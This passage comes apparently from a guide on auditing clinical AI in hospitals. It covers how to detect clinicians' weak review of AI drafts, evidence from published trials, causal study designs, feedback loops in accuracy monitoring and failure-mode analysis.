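The advice was wrong for 30% of the test mammograms, 22% of the draft replies and half of the written cases that Qazi and colleagues used. Hospitals would probably not keep a product that failed so often. People who see many errors may start to look for them, so the experiments may understate how often clinicians miss errors in practice. Biro and colleagues suspected that even their physicians had become less watchful because most drafts were sound.

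Other features of the experiments probably exaggerate the problem. The participants knew that their mistakes would not harm a patient. On a ward, a doctor has usually met the patient, can reopen the chart and works alongside nurses and pharmacists who may catch an error. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the draft replies and found that nearly all of them needed editing before sending. In the simulation, by contrast, more than a third of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice misleads some clinicians, but a hospital can't use their percentages to predict how often its own clinicians will be misled.

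### Signs of weak review in live records

In routine use, auditors rarely have a record of what a clinician thought before seeing the system's output. They can look for signs that clinicians accept outputs without much review, but each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it may suggest weak review | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Short time between opening a draft and signing it | Nobody could have read the text so fast | The doctor had already read it on another screen |
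| Many drafts signed unedited | Doctors sign whatever appears | The drafts are good |
| Small edit distance | Doctors fix commas and miss the content | A change of one word corrected a serious error |
| One site agrees with the system more than others | Its staff check less | Its cases are easier |

Review time is most useful when it is very short. A doctor who signs a 400-word note 12 seconds after opening it would have had to read 2,000 words a minute. At 300 words a minute, the note takes 80 seconds. Auditors can count the drafts signed too quickly for anyone to have read them, then ask the doctors who signed them how they work. Long review times are harder to interpret, because a draft can stay open while the doctor answers the telephone.

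Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the signed text. Auditors usually divide it by the length of the text to compare long notes with short ones. It measures how much the text changed but is a poor guide to how much the change matters. Correcting "10 mg" to "1 mg" takes one deletion, while reordering a sound paragraph may take hundreds of changes.

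Clinicians edit AI drafts for many reasons besides correcting errors. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Seventeen mentioned correcting factual errors, 25 mentioned billing or legal requirements, and 26 mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read. One doctor writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection. The study counted clinicians rather than edits, but its results suggest that a heavily edited note may have had few mistakes. Heavy editing can also mean that the drafts are poor. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, in which AI drafts often lacked clinical context and needed work.

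Light editing doesn't prove that a draft is good either. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) compared AI-drafted and physician-drafted summaries of hospital stays. The AI summaries needed less editing, so a dashboard of edit distances would have ranked them above the physicians', but they contained more invented statements. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* adds that the study covered 100 admissions, and that residents edited the summaries before senior doctors flagged the inaccuracies.

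The share of drafts used depends heavily on which drafts the hospital counts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the AI's draft replies. The software wrote a draft for every incoming message, including the 80% that received no response. If an auditor counted the drafts for those unanswered messages as rejections, the usage rate would reflect how many messages needed a reply.

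### The Stanford discharge-summary pilot

Every night from August to October 2025, an AI agent in a Stanford Health Care pilot summarized the stay of each patient on one medical unit and e-mailed the summary to the physician. *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes*, the journal report on the pilot, covers 384 discharges, and physicians used the AI's text in 219 of them (57%). Because most patients stayed several nights, the agent produced 1,274 drafts, and physicians used 17% of them.

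*MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract by the same team, describes the 219 summaries as used "with edits", so the pilot would pass a check for drafts that physicians sign unread. But the published results describe errors in the unedited drafts and do not show how many remained in the signed summaries.

Physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts, 88 of which they had used. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented statements in two, and judged that 88 of the 100 had no potential to cause harm. The true error rates may be higher, because physicians commented on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they rejected, which were probably worse. They also could not report errors they failed to notice. An auditor would ask reviewers who had not treated the patients to check a random sample of drafts, including rejected ones.

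The time measurements conflict too. The EHR's logs showed that median writing time fell by at most 2.9 minutes per summary for five of the seven physicians with earlier data, and rose for the other two. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that more than 65% of the physicians believed they had saved time, and nearly a third thought they had saved over 15 minutes per summary. Some of them probably overestimated. The logs may also miss part of the work, since Stanford University (2026) puts the time to write a summary at 15 to 30 minutes, while the longest median in the published comparison was 10.7 minutes. A physician who read the draft in her e-mail may have spent several minutes checking it before she opened the EHR, and an auditor who relied on EHR time alone could wrongly conclude that she had hardly looked at the draft.

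### Comparing sites: the Leeds imaging pilot

Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust piloted FAMOS, a service that monitors imaging AI from several vendors and shows the results on a dashboard. Radiologists also periodically reviewed cases and compared their readings with the AI's. The trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* says that one site showed "higher automation bias", meaning that its clinicians accepted the AI's outputs without enough scrutiny. The chief executive of Newton's Tree, which makes FAMOS, wrote the account. It gives no figures and does not explain how the team measured the bias. The account is evidence that a hospital can compare sites, but not that staff at one site were less careful.

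The method matters. For example, two sites might each use the same tool on 1,000 scans, with radiologists accepting all of its correct outputs.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's output was wrong | 40 | 120 |
| Radiologists accepted the wrong output | 10 | 60 |
| Overall agreement with the tool | 97% | 94% |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted | 25% | 50% |

Radiologists at Site B accept twice as large a share of the tool's mistakes as those at Site A, although Site A's radiologists agree with the tool more often overall. Auditors using only a dashboard of agreement rates would therefore choose Site A for extra training. To measure how often radiologists accept mistakes, the auditors need independent readers to judge which outputs were wrong without seeing what the tool or the first radiologist concluded.

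### Planting errors on purpose

The most direct way to test how well doctors review the system's output in live use is to plant an error. The hospital might have its agent occasionally insert a wrong dose into a pended order and record whether the doctor notices before signing. If she signs, the software blocks the order and notifies her of the test. The auditors know which outputs are wrong, and the doctor is working under normal pressure.

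The main objection to planting errors is the risk to patients, who have not agreed to the test and gain little from it. Suppose a hospital plants 200 wrong doses in a year, doctors sign 30% of them, and the block meant to stop the signed orders fails one time in 20. Three wrong doses would then go through. Blocking the order also can't stop a doctor from telling a nurse the wrong dose, or another program from copying it into a note. Even an error the doctor catches takes time that another patient may need.

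Planted errors can also damage trust. Staff who know about them may dismiss a real fault as another test and not report it. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, staff may concentrate on spotting the tests. A hospital that still wants to plant errors in live care would need approval from an ethics committee, general notice to staff, and a rule against planting them in urgent care or in any output that can take effect before someone withdraws it. For medication orders, the risk is hard to justify when auditors can answer most of the same questions with safer methods.

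The best substitute is usually to study errors that the system has already made. At the imaginary hospital, reviewers compare 300 of the agent's past drafts with the patients' charts, without seeing the signed versions, and find a serious error in 45. The auditors check the signed notes and see that doctors corrected 27 of the 45, or 60%. This method measures how doctors handled real mistakes without putting anyone at risk, and the auditors can tell the patient's doctor about any uncorrected error that still matters. It will miss errors that the reviewers also overlook.

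Auditors can use the same sample to check whether a sign of weak review, such as fast signing, is informative at a particular hospital. Suppose doctors took under 20 seconds to sign 12 of the 18 drafts with uncorrected errors, but were just as fast with two-thirds of the sound drafts. Signing speed would then not distinguish careless review from ordinary work at that hospital.

When errors are too rare to find this way, the hospital can plant them where no real patient is involved. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes an isolated environment for testing AI on patients' messages outside the live EHR. Doctors could review drafts about fictitious patients there during paid hours. Teaching exercises can serve a similar purpose. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes one in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limits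 and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot.

Keeping planted errors rare makes such a test more realistic but takes more of doctors' time. If 20 doctors each review 60 drafts, two of them faulty, the hospital gets 40 chances to see whether someone catches an error. At two minutes a draft, that takes 40 hours. Putting four errors into every 18 drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, would give the same 40 chances in six hours, but the doctors would soon learn to expect errors.

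## Measuring how the system changes decisions in live care

In an exercise with stored scans, auditors can ask radiologists for a first answer and calculate switching rates. On a ward, nobody records what the doctor would have done if the alert had never arrived. Each patient has two possible results: *Y*(1), whether she gets the treatment when staff see the output, and *Y*(0), whether she gets it when they don't. The system's effect on decisions is the difference between the two averages:

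effect = average of *Y*(1) − average of *Y*(0)

Only one of the two results happens for each patient, so auditors need other patients to estimate the result that didn't happen. The table lists four ways to find these patients, from strongest to weakest.

| Design | Comparison | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised display | Patients or clinicians assigned by chance to see the output or not | Showing outputs for one group doesn't change the care of the other |
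| Staggered rollout | Clinics that have the system and clinics still waiting for it, in random order | The analysis separates the system's effect from other changes over time |
| Threshold comparison | Patients who score just above and just below the alert's cut-off | Nothing else changes at the cut-off |
| Before-and-after series | The same wards before and after the switch-on | The earlier trend would have continued |

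### Silent mode as a baseline

Silent mode identifies the patients who would have triggered an alert, which helps with all four designs. Suppose the imaginary hospital runs its sepsis score silently for eight weeks. In that time, 300 patients reach a score of 60, and 105 of them (35%) get an antibiotic within three hours. In the next eight weeks, with alerts on, another 300 patients reach 60, and 132 (44%) get one. An acceptance rate would count all 132 as responses to the alert. The silent period suggests that about 105 of them would have had the drug anyway and that the alert added 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 17).

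Silent scores also keep the two groups comparable, because a score of 60 means the same in both periods as long as the model version and data feeds stay the same. If the auditors chose patients by sepsis diagnosis instead, the later group might include milder cases, because doctors who receive the alert may diagnose sepsis more readily.

A silent period gives a valid baseline only if staff can't see the scores, so the auditors at this hospital would have to switch off the bed managers' screen as well as the nurses' messages. Comparing a silent period with a later live one is still a before-and-after comparison, with all its weaknesses. Silent mode works best when the software scores all patients over the same period but shows the results for only some of them.

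### Randomising patients

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Taiwan of a model that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG) to estimate whether the heart pumps out too little blood with each beat. The researchers assigned 13,631 inpatients to two groups by medical record number. The model scored everyone, but doctors saw an on-screen alert only for high-risk patients in the intervention group. Within 30 days, doctors had newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of the intervention group and 1.1% of the control group.

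Overall, the alert did not lead to more echocardiograms, the heart scans that confirm the diagnosis. About 17% of patients in each group had one.

| High-risk patients | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 629 | 583 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 231 (37%) | 248 (43%) |
| Newly diagnosed | 79 (13%) | 50 (9%) |
| Share of echocardiograms that found the condition | 34% | 20% |

The alert seems to have changed which patients doctors tested, which an auditor who only counted tests would have missed. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alerts prompted doctors to consult cardiologists more often (29.3% against 23.5%) and that the cardiologists then picked the right patients, but they looked for this explanation only after seeing the results. In an earlier primary care trial that they cite, a similar tool did increase the number of echocardiograms, so the same kind of alert can affect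 decisions differently in different places.

The trial's results warrant caution. Its registration originally specified 84,000 patients, a stricter definition of the condition and 90 days of follow-up. The team updated the registration in October 2024, more than a year after the last patients had entered the trial. Deaths also did not differ between the groups.

Clinicians can also agree with a model without changing their decisions. In *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, Mazor, Farhat and colleagues (2025) used a model to find patients whose cancer was advancing and who would probably need a new treatment, then e-mailed their oncologists a list of suitable clinical trials. In 71% of survey responses, the oncologists agreed that a new treatment was worth considering, and in another 11% they had already changed the treatment. Yet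 2.20% of patients in the e-mail group joined a trial, compared with 2.03% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most of the 20,707 patients never triggered an e-mail, so including them in the comparison could have hidden an effect. Because the model had also run silently on the control group, the researchers could restrict the comparison to the 2,127 patients it had picked out at least once. Among these patients, 18.1% of the e-mail group and 18.5% of the control group joined a trial. Oncologists answered only 12% of the e-mails, so the survey may overstate how many agreed.

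### Randomising clinicians

When the same clinician treats patients in both groups, alerts about some of them may make her more watchful with the rest. The control group then improves too, and the trial underestimates the effect. Researchers can avoid this by randomising clinicians instead of patients, but they then need more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to get similar care. If each clinician sees *m* patients and *ρ* measures how similar those patients' results are, the number of patients needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 91 patients per clinician and a *ρ* of 0.02, the factor is 2.8, so 9,300 patients provide about as much information as 3,300 unrelated ones.

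Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, show how much the results depend on what is measured. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks a visit in the background as the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red result, interrupting the clinician only if it is red. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool, after Penda had given it to half its clinicians. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

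Some of the improvement may come from fuller notes, because the reviewers judged written records and the tool warns about gaps such as missing vital signs. The research team included staff from Penda and from OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

The clinicians also learned from the tool. The share of visits whose first result was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, as clinicians started to avoid the errors the tool looks for. An auditor who tracked red alerts might misread this fall as a sign that the tool had become less useful. Such learning also weakens any design that switches a system off to recover the old baseline, because clinicians keep what they have learned.

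The later study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, was a randomised trial with 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results may differ in direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group.

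Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not differ measurably between the groups, although those comparisons involved few patients. The trial therefore supports the finding that the tool changes clinicians' notes, but it does not establish how much the tool changes what they do. Penda had used earlier versions of the tool since February 2024, and many clinicians in the control group had probably learned from them.

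The trial also shows why an audit should measure decisions as well as patients' health. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that a trial in such a setting would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest improvement in health. Decisions such as prescribing a drug are far more common than treatment failures, so a single hospital is more likely to detect a change in decisions.

### When the notes look the same

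PreA is a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked directly whether it had altered the doctors' thinking. They randomised 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to use PreA alone, use it with a helper, or not use it. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used it alone and 4.4 minutes for those who did not use it.

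Using 876 of the doctors' notes, the team then trained software to tell which ones came from patients who had used PreA. Its F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its PreA labels that were correct, was 0.57. A coin toss would score about the same, because about two-thirds of the notes came from PreA patients. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly either. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote.

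It is good evidence against wholesale copying, which the trial's design already made difficult by having doctors read the report on the patient's phone so that they couldn't paste it into the record. But these comparisons could miss other kinds of influence. If PreA leads a doctor to order a CT scan instead of an X-ray, the number of tests stays the same. If it prompts an extra test for one patient and makes a test unnecessary for another, the average stays the same. Many entries in the notes were also blank. Of the 72 doctors who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 valued its diagnostic suggestions, so it probably had some influence.

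The doctors' diagnoses largely agreed with PreA's in 67% of cases, but nobody knows how often they would have agreed if the doctors hadn't seen its reports. The researchers could have measured this by having patients in the control group talk to the chatbot too and having the software hide the reports from their doctors.

Before auditors can claim that a system has no influence, they have to decide what size of change is too small to matter and show that the data rule out anything larger. Suppose doctors at the imaginary hospital prescribe an antibiotic for 40% of 300 patients with the agent's draft and 40% of 300 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +8 percentage points, so the agent could be changing the decision for about one patient in 13 without the auditors noticing.

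### Staggered rollout

Hospitals often introduce a system ward by ward. If they choose the order at random, the wards still waiting serve as a comparison group, and every ward eventually gets the system.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (2023), by Manz, Zhang and colleagues, reports a trial of prompts for serious illness conversations at nine cancer clinics in Pennsylvania. The clinics were arranged in eight groups, and all began with usual care. Every four weeks, two more groups started using the system, until all had it by week 17. A model picked out patients with at least a 10% risk of dying within 180 days. Clinicians got a weekly list of these patients, a text message on the morning of each appointment, and an e-mail that compared their record with their colleagues'. Documented conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%.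 Both percentages refer to patients the model had identified as high-risk, because it also ran during the control periods, without alerting clinicians.

The design's weakness is that most control appointments fall early and most appointments with the system fall late, so any other change over those months can look like an effect of the system. The raw figures were 59 of 1,754 control appointments (3.4%) and 510 of 3,765 appointments with the system (13.5%), so the odds of a conversation were 4.5 times as high with the prompts. After adjustment for clinic group and period, they were 2.6 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.7). Applied to the starting rate of 3.4%, the adjusted ratio would give roughly 8%, which is still a large increase but well short of 13.5%.

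Adjustment made no such difference in the trial's first report, *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (2020), by Manz, Parikh and colleagues. That report covered only the rollout and found a rise from 3.6% to 15.2%, or 11.6 percentage points both before and after adjustment. The longer analysis adds almost six months with no clinics left for comparison, and its last weeks overlapped with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The rise is therefore well established, but its exact size depends on how the analysis accounts for time.

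The trial also does not isolate the model's contribution. Conversations became more common even with patients the model had not identified, rising from 0.9% to 3.0% of appointments. Clinicians may have started to think about prognosis more generally, or they may have responded to being compared with colleagues, since the comparison counted conversations with all patients.

A follow-on trial varied some parts of the intervention. According to an abstract in the *Proceedings of the 16th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2024), clinicians in every group, including the control group, received messages that identified high-risk patients. Some clinicians also got reports comparing them with colleagues, and some patients got a questionnaire to prepare them for the conversation. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* gives the share of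 patients who had a conversation within six months: 11.2% in the control group, 11.5% with the reports, 11.5% with the questionnaire and 14.1% with both. The reports alone apparently added little. This makes it more plausible that the lists and reminders accounted for much of the effect in the first trial, but every group received the predictions, so their effect is still unmeasured.

### Comparing patients at the alert threshold

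A hospital that has already switched its alert on everywhere can still estimate how the alert affects treatment by comparing patients just below and just above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 60, for example, a patient who scores 60 triggers an alert and one who scores 59 does not, though the two are hardly different. If treatment suddenly becomes more common at 60, the alert is the likely reason. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

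At the imaginary hospital, auditors calculate how many patients with scores from 50 to 69 receive an antibiotic within three hours. They can't simply compare the averages above and below the alert's cut-off of 60, because patients with higher scores are sicker and get more treatment even without an alert. Suppose that on each side of the cut-off, the share treated rises by one percentage point for each point of the score. The average is 24.5% for scores of 50 to 59 and 46.5% for scores of 60 to 69. Of this 22-point gap, 10 points come from the difference in illness. To remove that difference, the auditors fit a line to each side and compare the two lines at 60. The lower line reaches 30% there and the upper one starts at 42%, so the alert adds 12 percentage points.

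Some alerts never reach a screen. If the hospital displayed only 80% of them, the 12 points are an average over patients whose nurses saw the alert and patients whose nurses did not. The effect of a displayed alert is larger:

effect of a displayed alert = jump in treatment / jump in display = 12 / 0.80 = 15 points

This assumes that an undisplayed alert has no effect. The same formula helps when scores change during a stay, as live scores do every 15 minutes. The auditors might classify patients by their first score of 50 or more, but a patient who starts at 58 may reach 63 half an hour later and trigger an alert. If alerts are soon displayed for 20% of patients who start just below the cut-off, the jump in display is only 60 points, and the estimated effect rises to 20. The auditors should not classify patients by their highest score of the stay, because treatment can stop a score from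 rising.

Several checks can expose a false result:

- Age, earlier illnesses and tests done before the score should not jump at 60. If they do, the two groups differ in more than the alert.
- The number of patients should not pile up on one side. A pile-up just below 60 might mean that staff repeat a measurement to avoid an alert.
- No other rule should use the same cut-off. If the bed managers' screen also turns red at 60, the jump includes whatever they do about it.
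- The same calculation on data from silent mode should show no jump.

The method needs many patients because only those near the cut-off contribute to the estimate, and the fitted lines are least certain at their ends. With 500 patients on each side of the cut-off, the 95% confidence interval around the 12-point estimate would run from about 0 to 24.

The result applies only to patients with scores near 60. A patient who scores 95 is usually so obviously ill that doctors treat her at once, so the alert may add almost nothing. The auditors can't confirm this from the data, because every patient with a score of 95 triggers an alert, which leaves no one to compare her with. They also can't tell what would happen if the hospital lowered the cut-off to 40, because the extra alerts could also change how nurses respond. They can reasonably use the result to predict the effect of a small change,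 such as lowering the cut-off from 60 to 58.

### Before-and-after series

Often the only data available are monthly figures from before and after the alert was switched on. Suppose 33% of high-scoring patients received an antibiotic within three hours in the 12 months before the alert and 42% in the six months after, a rise of 9 points. Suppose also that the share had already been climbing by half a point a month. The midpoints of the two periods are nine months apart, so the old trend would have added 4.5 points, which leaves 4.5 for the alert.

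Even this smaller figure is right only if the trend would have continued. A new sepsis guideline, a training week or a bad influenza season at about the same time could account for it. Comparison with wards that did not get the alert can help rule out some of these explanations. If treatment there also rose by 4 points above its own trend, the alert probably did very little. The auditors should also leave out, or report separately, the first weeks after the switch-on, when staff are still learning to use the alert.

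### How successful treatment lowers measured accuracy

An alert that leads to effective treatment can lower the model's precision, the share of flagged patients who have the predicted event, just as it can lower the AUROC. Suppose the sepsis alert flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment, so the model's precision is 40%. Doctors now treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations. Only 20 patients deteriorate, and the measured precision falls to 20%, although the model is exactly the same. In general:

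measured precision = true precision × (1 − *t* × *e*)

Here *t* is the share of at-risk flagged patients who get treatment because of the alert, and *e* is the share of deteriorations that treatment prevents. If the alert led doctors to treat only 60% of these patients, the measured precision would be 28%.

A broken model can produce the same figure. If the lactate feed fails and the alert starts to flag the wrong patients, perhaps only 20 in 100 of those flagged would deteriorate without treatment. If staff then ignore the alerts, measured precision is again 20%. Auditors therefore can't tell from this figure alone whether the alert is working well or failing.

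A hospital that misreads the fall may make things worse. Its analysts might retrain the model on the new records, in which many patients with fever and a raised lactate did well because doctors treated them early. Unless the analysts account for the treatment, the new model will associate those signs with good outcomes and give such patients lower scores, so the alert will stop firing for the patients it had been helping.

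### How withheld treatment raises it

The opposite happens when a forecast leads staff to give *less* treatment, as in the radiotherapy example by van Amsterdam and colleagues. Suppose a model predicts that 100 cardiac arrest patients will die. With full intensive care, 60 of them would die. Doctors trust the forecast and limit treatment for all 100, and 90 die. The model's measured precision is 90%, and the 30 extra deaths count as correct predictions.

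To detect this, auditors have to check what care the patients received. Some patients with the same forecast may have had full treatment, for example because their families asked for it. Their survival gives a first indication, though they may have been healthier to begin with. For any output that could lead staff to hold back care, auditors should treat a rise in accuracy after launch as a reason to look at the treatment records.

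### Correcting the accuracy figure

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to monitor a model whose predictions affect treatment. Its example model predicts whether a patient will have to return to hospital within 30 days. The doctor can book a follow-up appointment after five days or send the patient home without one.

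One remedy is to estimate the model's precision from untreated patients, correcting for how doctors chose whom to treat. Each untreated patient counts 1/*p* times, where *p* is the chance that a similar patient goes untreated. The 100 flagged sepsis patients might divide as follows.

| Kind of patient | Flagged | Chance of no treatment | Untreated | Deteriorated | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
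| Frail | 60 | 10% | 6 | 3 | 3 / 0.10 = 30 |
| Robust | 40 | 40% | 16 | 4 | 4 / 0.40 = 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 22 | 7 | 40 |

Without weights, the estimated deterioration rate is 7 of 22 untreated patients, or 32%, which is too low because doctors mostly left the robust patients untreated. The weighted count recovers the true 40%, but this estimate is fragile: one more deterioration among the six untreated frail patients would raise it by 10 points. If doctors treat every frail patient, the method fails completely, and this becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate. The weights are also correct only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patient's risk, which nobody can verify from the records alone.

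Feng and colleagues consider three things a monitor could check.

| What the monitor checks | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, with weights | Easy to understand | Slow to detect a decline; needs an initial period to learn how doctors choose treatment |
| Accuracy in chosen groups of patients, with weights | Can detect a decline in one group, and can leave out groups whom doctors always treat | Needs the same initial period and more data; the hospital must choose the right groups |
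| Whether forecasts are too extreme for any group, without weights | Works even if doctors treat every patient of some kind | Unfamiliar measure; also raises an alarm if the model was poorly calibrated from the start |

In simulations of a model that suddenly became less accurate, the third check was consistently the best at detecting the decline among the methods that allow for treatment. A monitor that ignored treatment was the fastest of all when the model declined for every patient, because measured precision had already dropped at launch. In some other cases it was one of the slowest.

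These results come only from simulations. The third check also needs a model that predicts each patient's risk both with and without treatment. The imaginary hospital's sepsis alert produces a single score, so the hospital would have to replace the model or use one of the weighted methods.

Auditors can also run each check on data from patients whose treatment the hospital has randomised. They then know the chance of treatment and do not have to guess what influenced the doctors. In the simulations, using randomised data sped up detection only in some cases. Randomising may be acceptable for a follow-up appointment, but no hospital could randomise antibiotics for sepsis.

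A gentler option is to randomise the alert and leave doctors free to treat. The imaginary hospital could hide a random 5% of its 2,000 yearly alerts. It could then measure how often patients with the 100 hidden alerts deteriorate under ordinary care, and compare them with the other patients to estimate the alert's effect. This doesn't measure the risk without any treatment, because doctors will recognise and treat many of these patients without the alert. The estimated deterioration rate is also rough. If 30 of the 100 deteriorate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 40%.

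### Is it right to withhold an alert?

If alerts work, hiding them harms some patients. For example, if an alert prevents deterioration in three of every 100 patients it flags, hiding it for 100 flagged patients a year means three more patients deteriorate each year. In the Taiwanese trial, the model marked 583 control patients as high-risk, and their doctors never received the alert.

The case for withholding a system's output from clinicians is strongest before the system goes live, when nobody knows whether it helps and patients in the hidden group get the care that everyone had until then. The case weakens as evidence of benefit builds up. A staggered rollout is easier to defend than a permanent control group, particularly when some wards would have to wait anyway because the hospital can't train all its staff at once. The threshold and before-and-after designs don't require withholding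 any output.

Ethics committees have differed on consent. The committees for the Pennsylvania trial and the trial of e-mails to oncologists waived consent because they considered the risk minimal. The trial in Taiwan obtained consent from doctors but not from patients. The PreA trial and the later Penda trial asked patients for consent. A waiver is easier to justify for a reminder to hold a conversation than for a sepsis alert, where a delay of a few hours can be dangerous.

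A hospital can also design the comparison to limit the risk. It might show every alert at a score of 80 or above, randomise only those from 60 to 79, where the benefit is least certain, and ask an independent committee to stop the comparison if the hidden group does worse. The results would apply only to scores from 60 to 79. Alternatively, the hospital could keep all existing alerts and randomise additional ones. If 400 patients a year have a highest score of 55 to 59, it could show an alert for a random half of them. The auditors would learn whether a lower cut-off changes treatment, but the nurses would have about 200 more alerts a year to answer, many of them false alarms.

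## Tracing a failure through the whole chain

Every part of a clinical AI system can pass its own check while the system helps few patients. At the imaginary hospital, three teams look after the sepsis alert. The analysts want it to flag at least 75% of patients with sepsis. The IT department wants at least 85% of messages to reach someone on duty, and the wards want staff to assess at least half of the patients whose messages get through within an hour. All three teams meet their targets. The auditors then follow 1,000 patients with sepsis, a little more than a year's worth, through all three steps.

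| Stage | Patients left | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has sepsis | 1,000 | – |
| The alert fires | 800 | 80% |
| It fires before treatment has begun | 400 | 50% |
| The message reaches someone on duty | 360 | 90% |
| Staff assess the patient within an hour | 216 | 60% |
| Treatment changes | 108 | 50% |

Doctors changed treatment after a timely alert for 108 of the 1,000 patients, and they would have made some of those changes without the alert. The largest loss occurs because half of the flagged patients were already getting treatment when the alert fired, which no team measures.

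The final number is a product:

1,000 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 108

Raising one rate from *p* to *q* multiplies the result by *q*/*p*. A better model that flags 90% of patients instead of 80% would bring the total to about 122. Raising timely assessment on the wards from 60% to 90% would bring it to 162, a gain nearly four times as large.

This comparison assumes that the other rates stay fixed, but they often change. If the hospital flags more patients by lowering the alert's threshold, nurses also get more false alarms. If that reduced timely assessment from 60% to 50%, only 101 patients would have their treatment changed, fewer than before. Lowering the threshold increases that number only if timely assessment stays above about 53%. The alert may also detect the extra patients' sepsis late, after a doctor has started treatment. Similarly, nurses might reach 90% of patients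 in time by rushing, but the gain disappears if fewer than a third of their assessments lead to a change.

The auditors also have to calculate each rate among the patients who remain at that stage. The wards' report may cover all alerts, most of them false, so its figure may not hold for the 360 patients in the table.

### The medical algorithmic audit

The chain calculation needs patients who have already gone through the system, but a hospital can also look for faults before they cause harm. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure that starts with the system's intended use and intended effect on care. The auditors then map the software and the clinical task around it, collect documents and data, test the system, and decide what to do about the errors they find.

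The mapping relies on failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. A team lists each step of a process, the ways it could fail and what would follow. The team then scores each risk for severity, likely frequency and, where useful, how hard it is to detect, and combines the scores into a risk priority number. This number only helps the team decide what to examine first. Liu and colleagues stress that it is not a measure of safety and that no particular value makes a risk acceptable.

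In one example, an auditor examined hip fracture detection software with an overall error rate of 2.5%. The auditor reviewed the errors one by one and noticed that abnormal bones and joints appeared among them more often than expected. The auditor then labelled all such cases in the data and found that the software's error rate on them was 50%.

For the sepsis alert, the auditors score severity and frequency from 1 to 4, as the hip fracture audit did, and multiply them.

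| Possible failure | Consequence | Severity | Frequency | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score too low in patients on beta-blockers, which slow the pulse | Late treatment | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Lactate results stop arriving | Late treatment | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Alert for ordinary fever after surgery | Needless blood tests | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The auditors test the top item first. Suppose the alert misses 27 of 60 patients with sepsis who take beta-blockers (45%), but only 20% of all patients with sepsis. The group is small, and auditors who test many groups will find some large differences by chance, so Liu and colleagues advise confirming such a result in a larger sample.

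### System-theoretic process analysis

Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis to look for harm that can occur even when no part has broken. They treat a hospital ward, for example, as a set of controllers, which are people, organisations or programs that act on something and get feedback about the result. They name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what, look for actions that could lead to a loss, and work out why each might happen.

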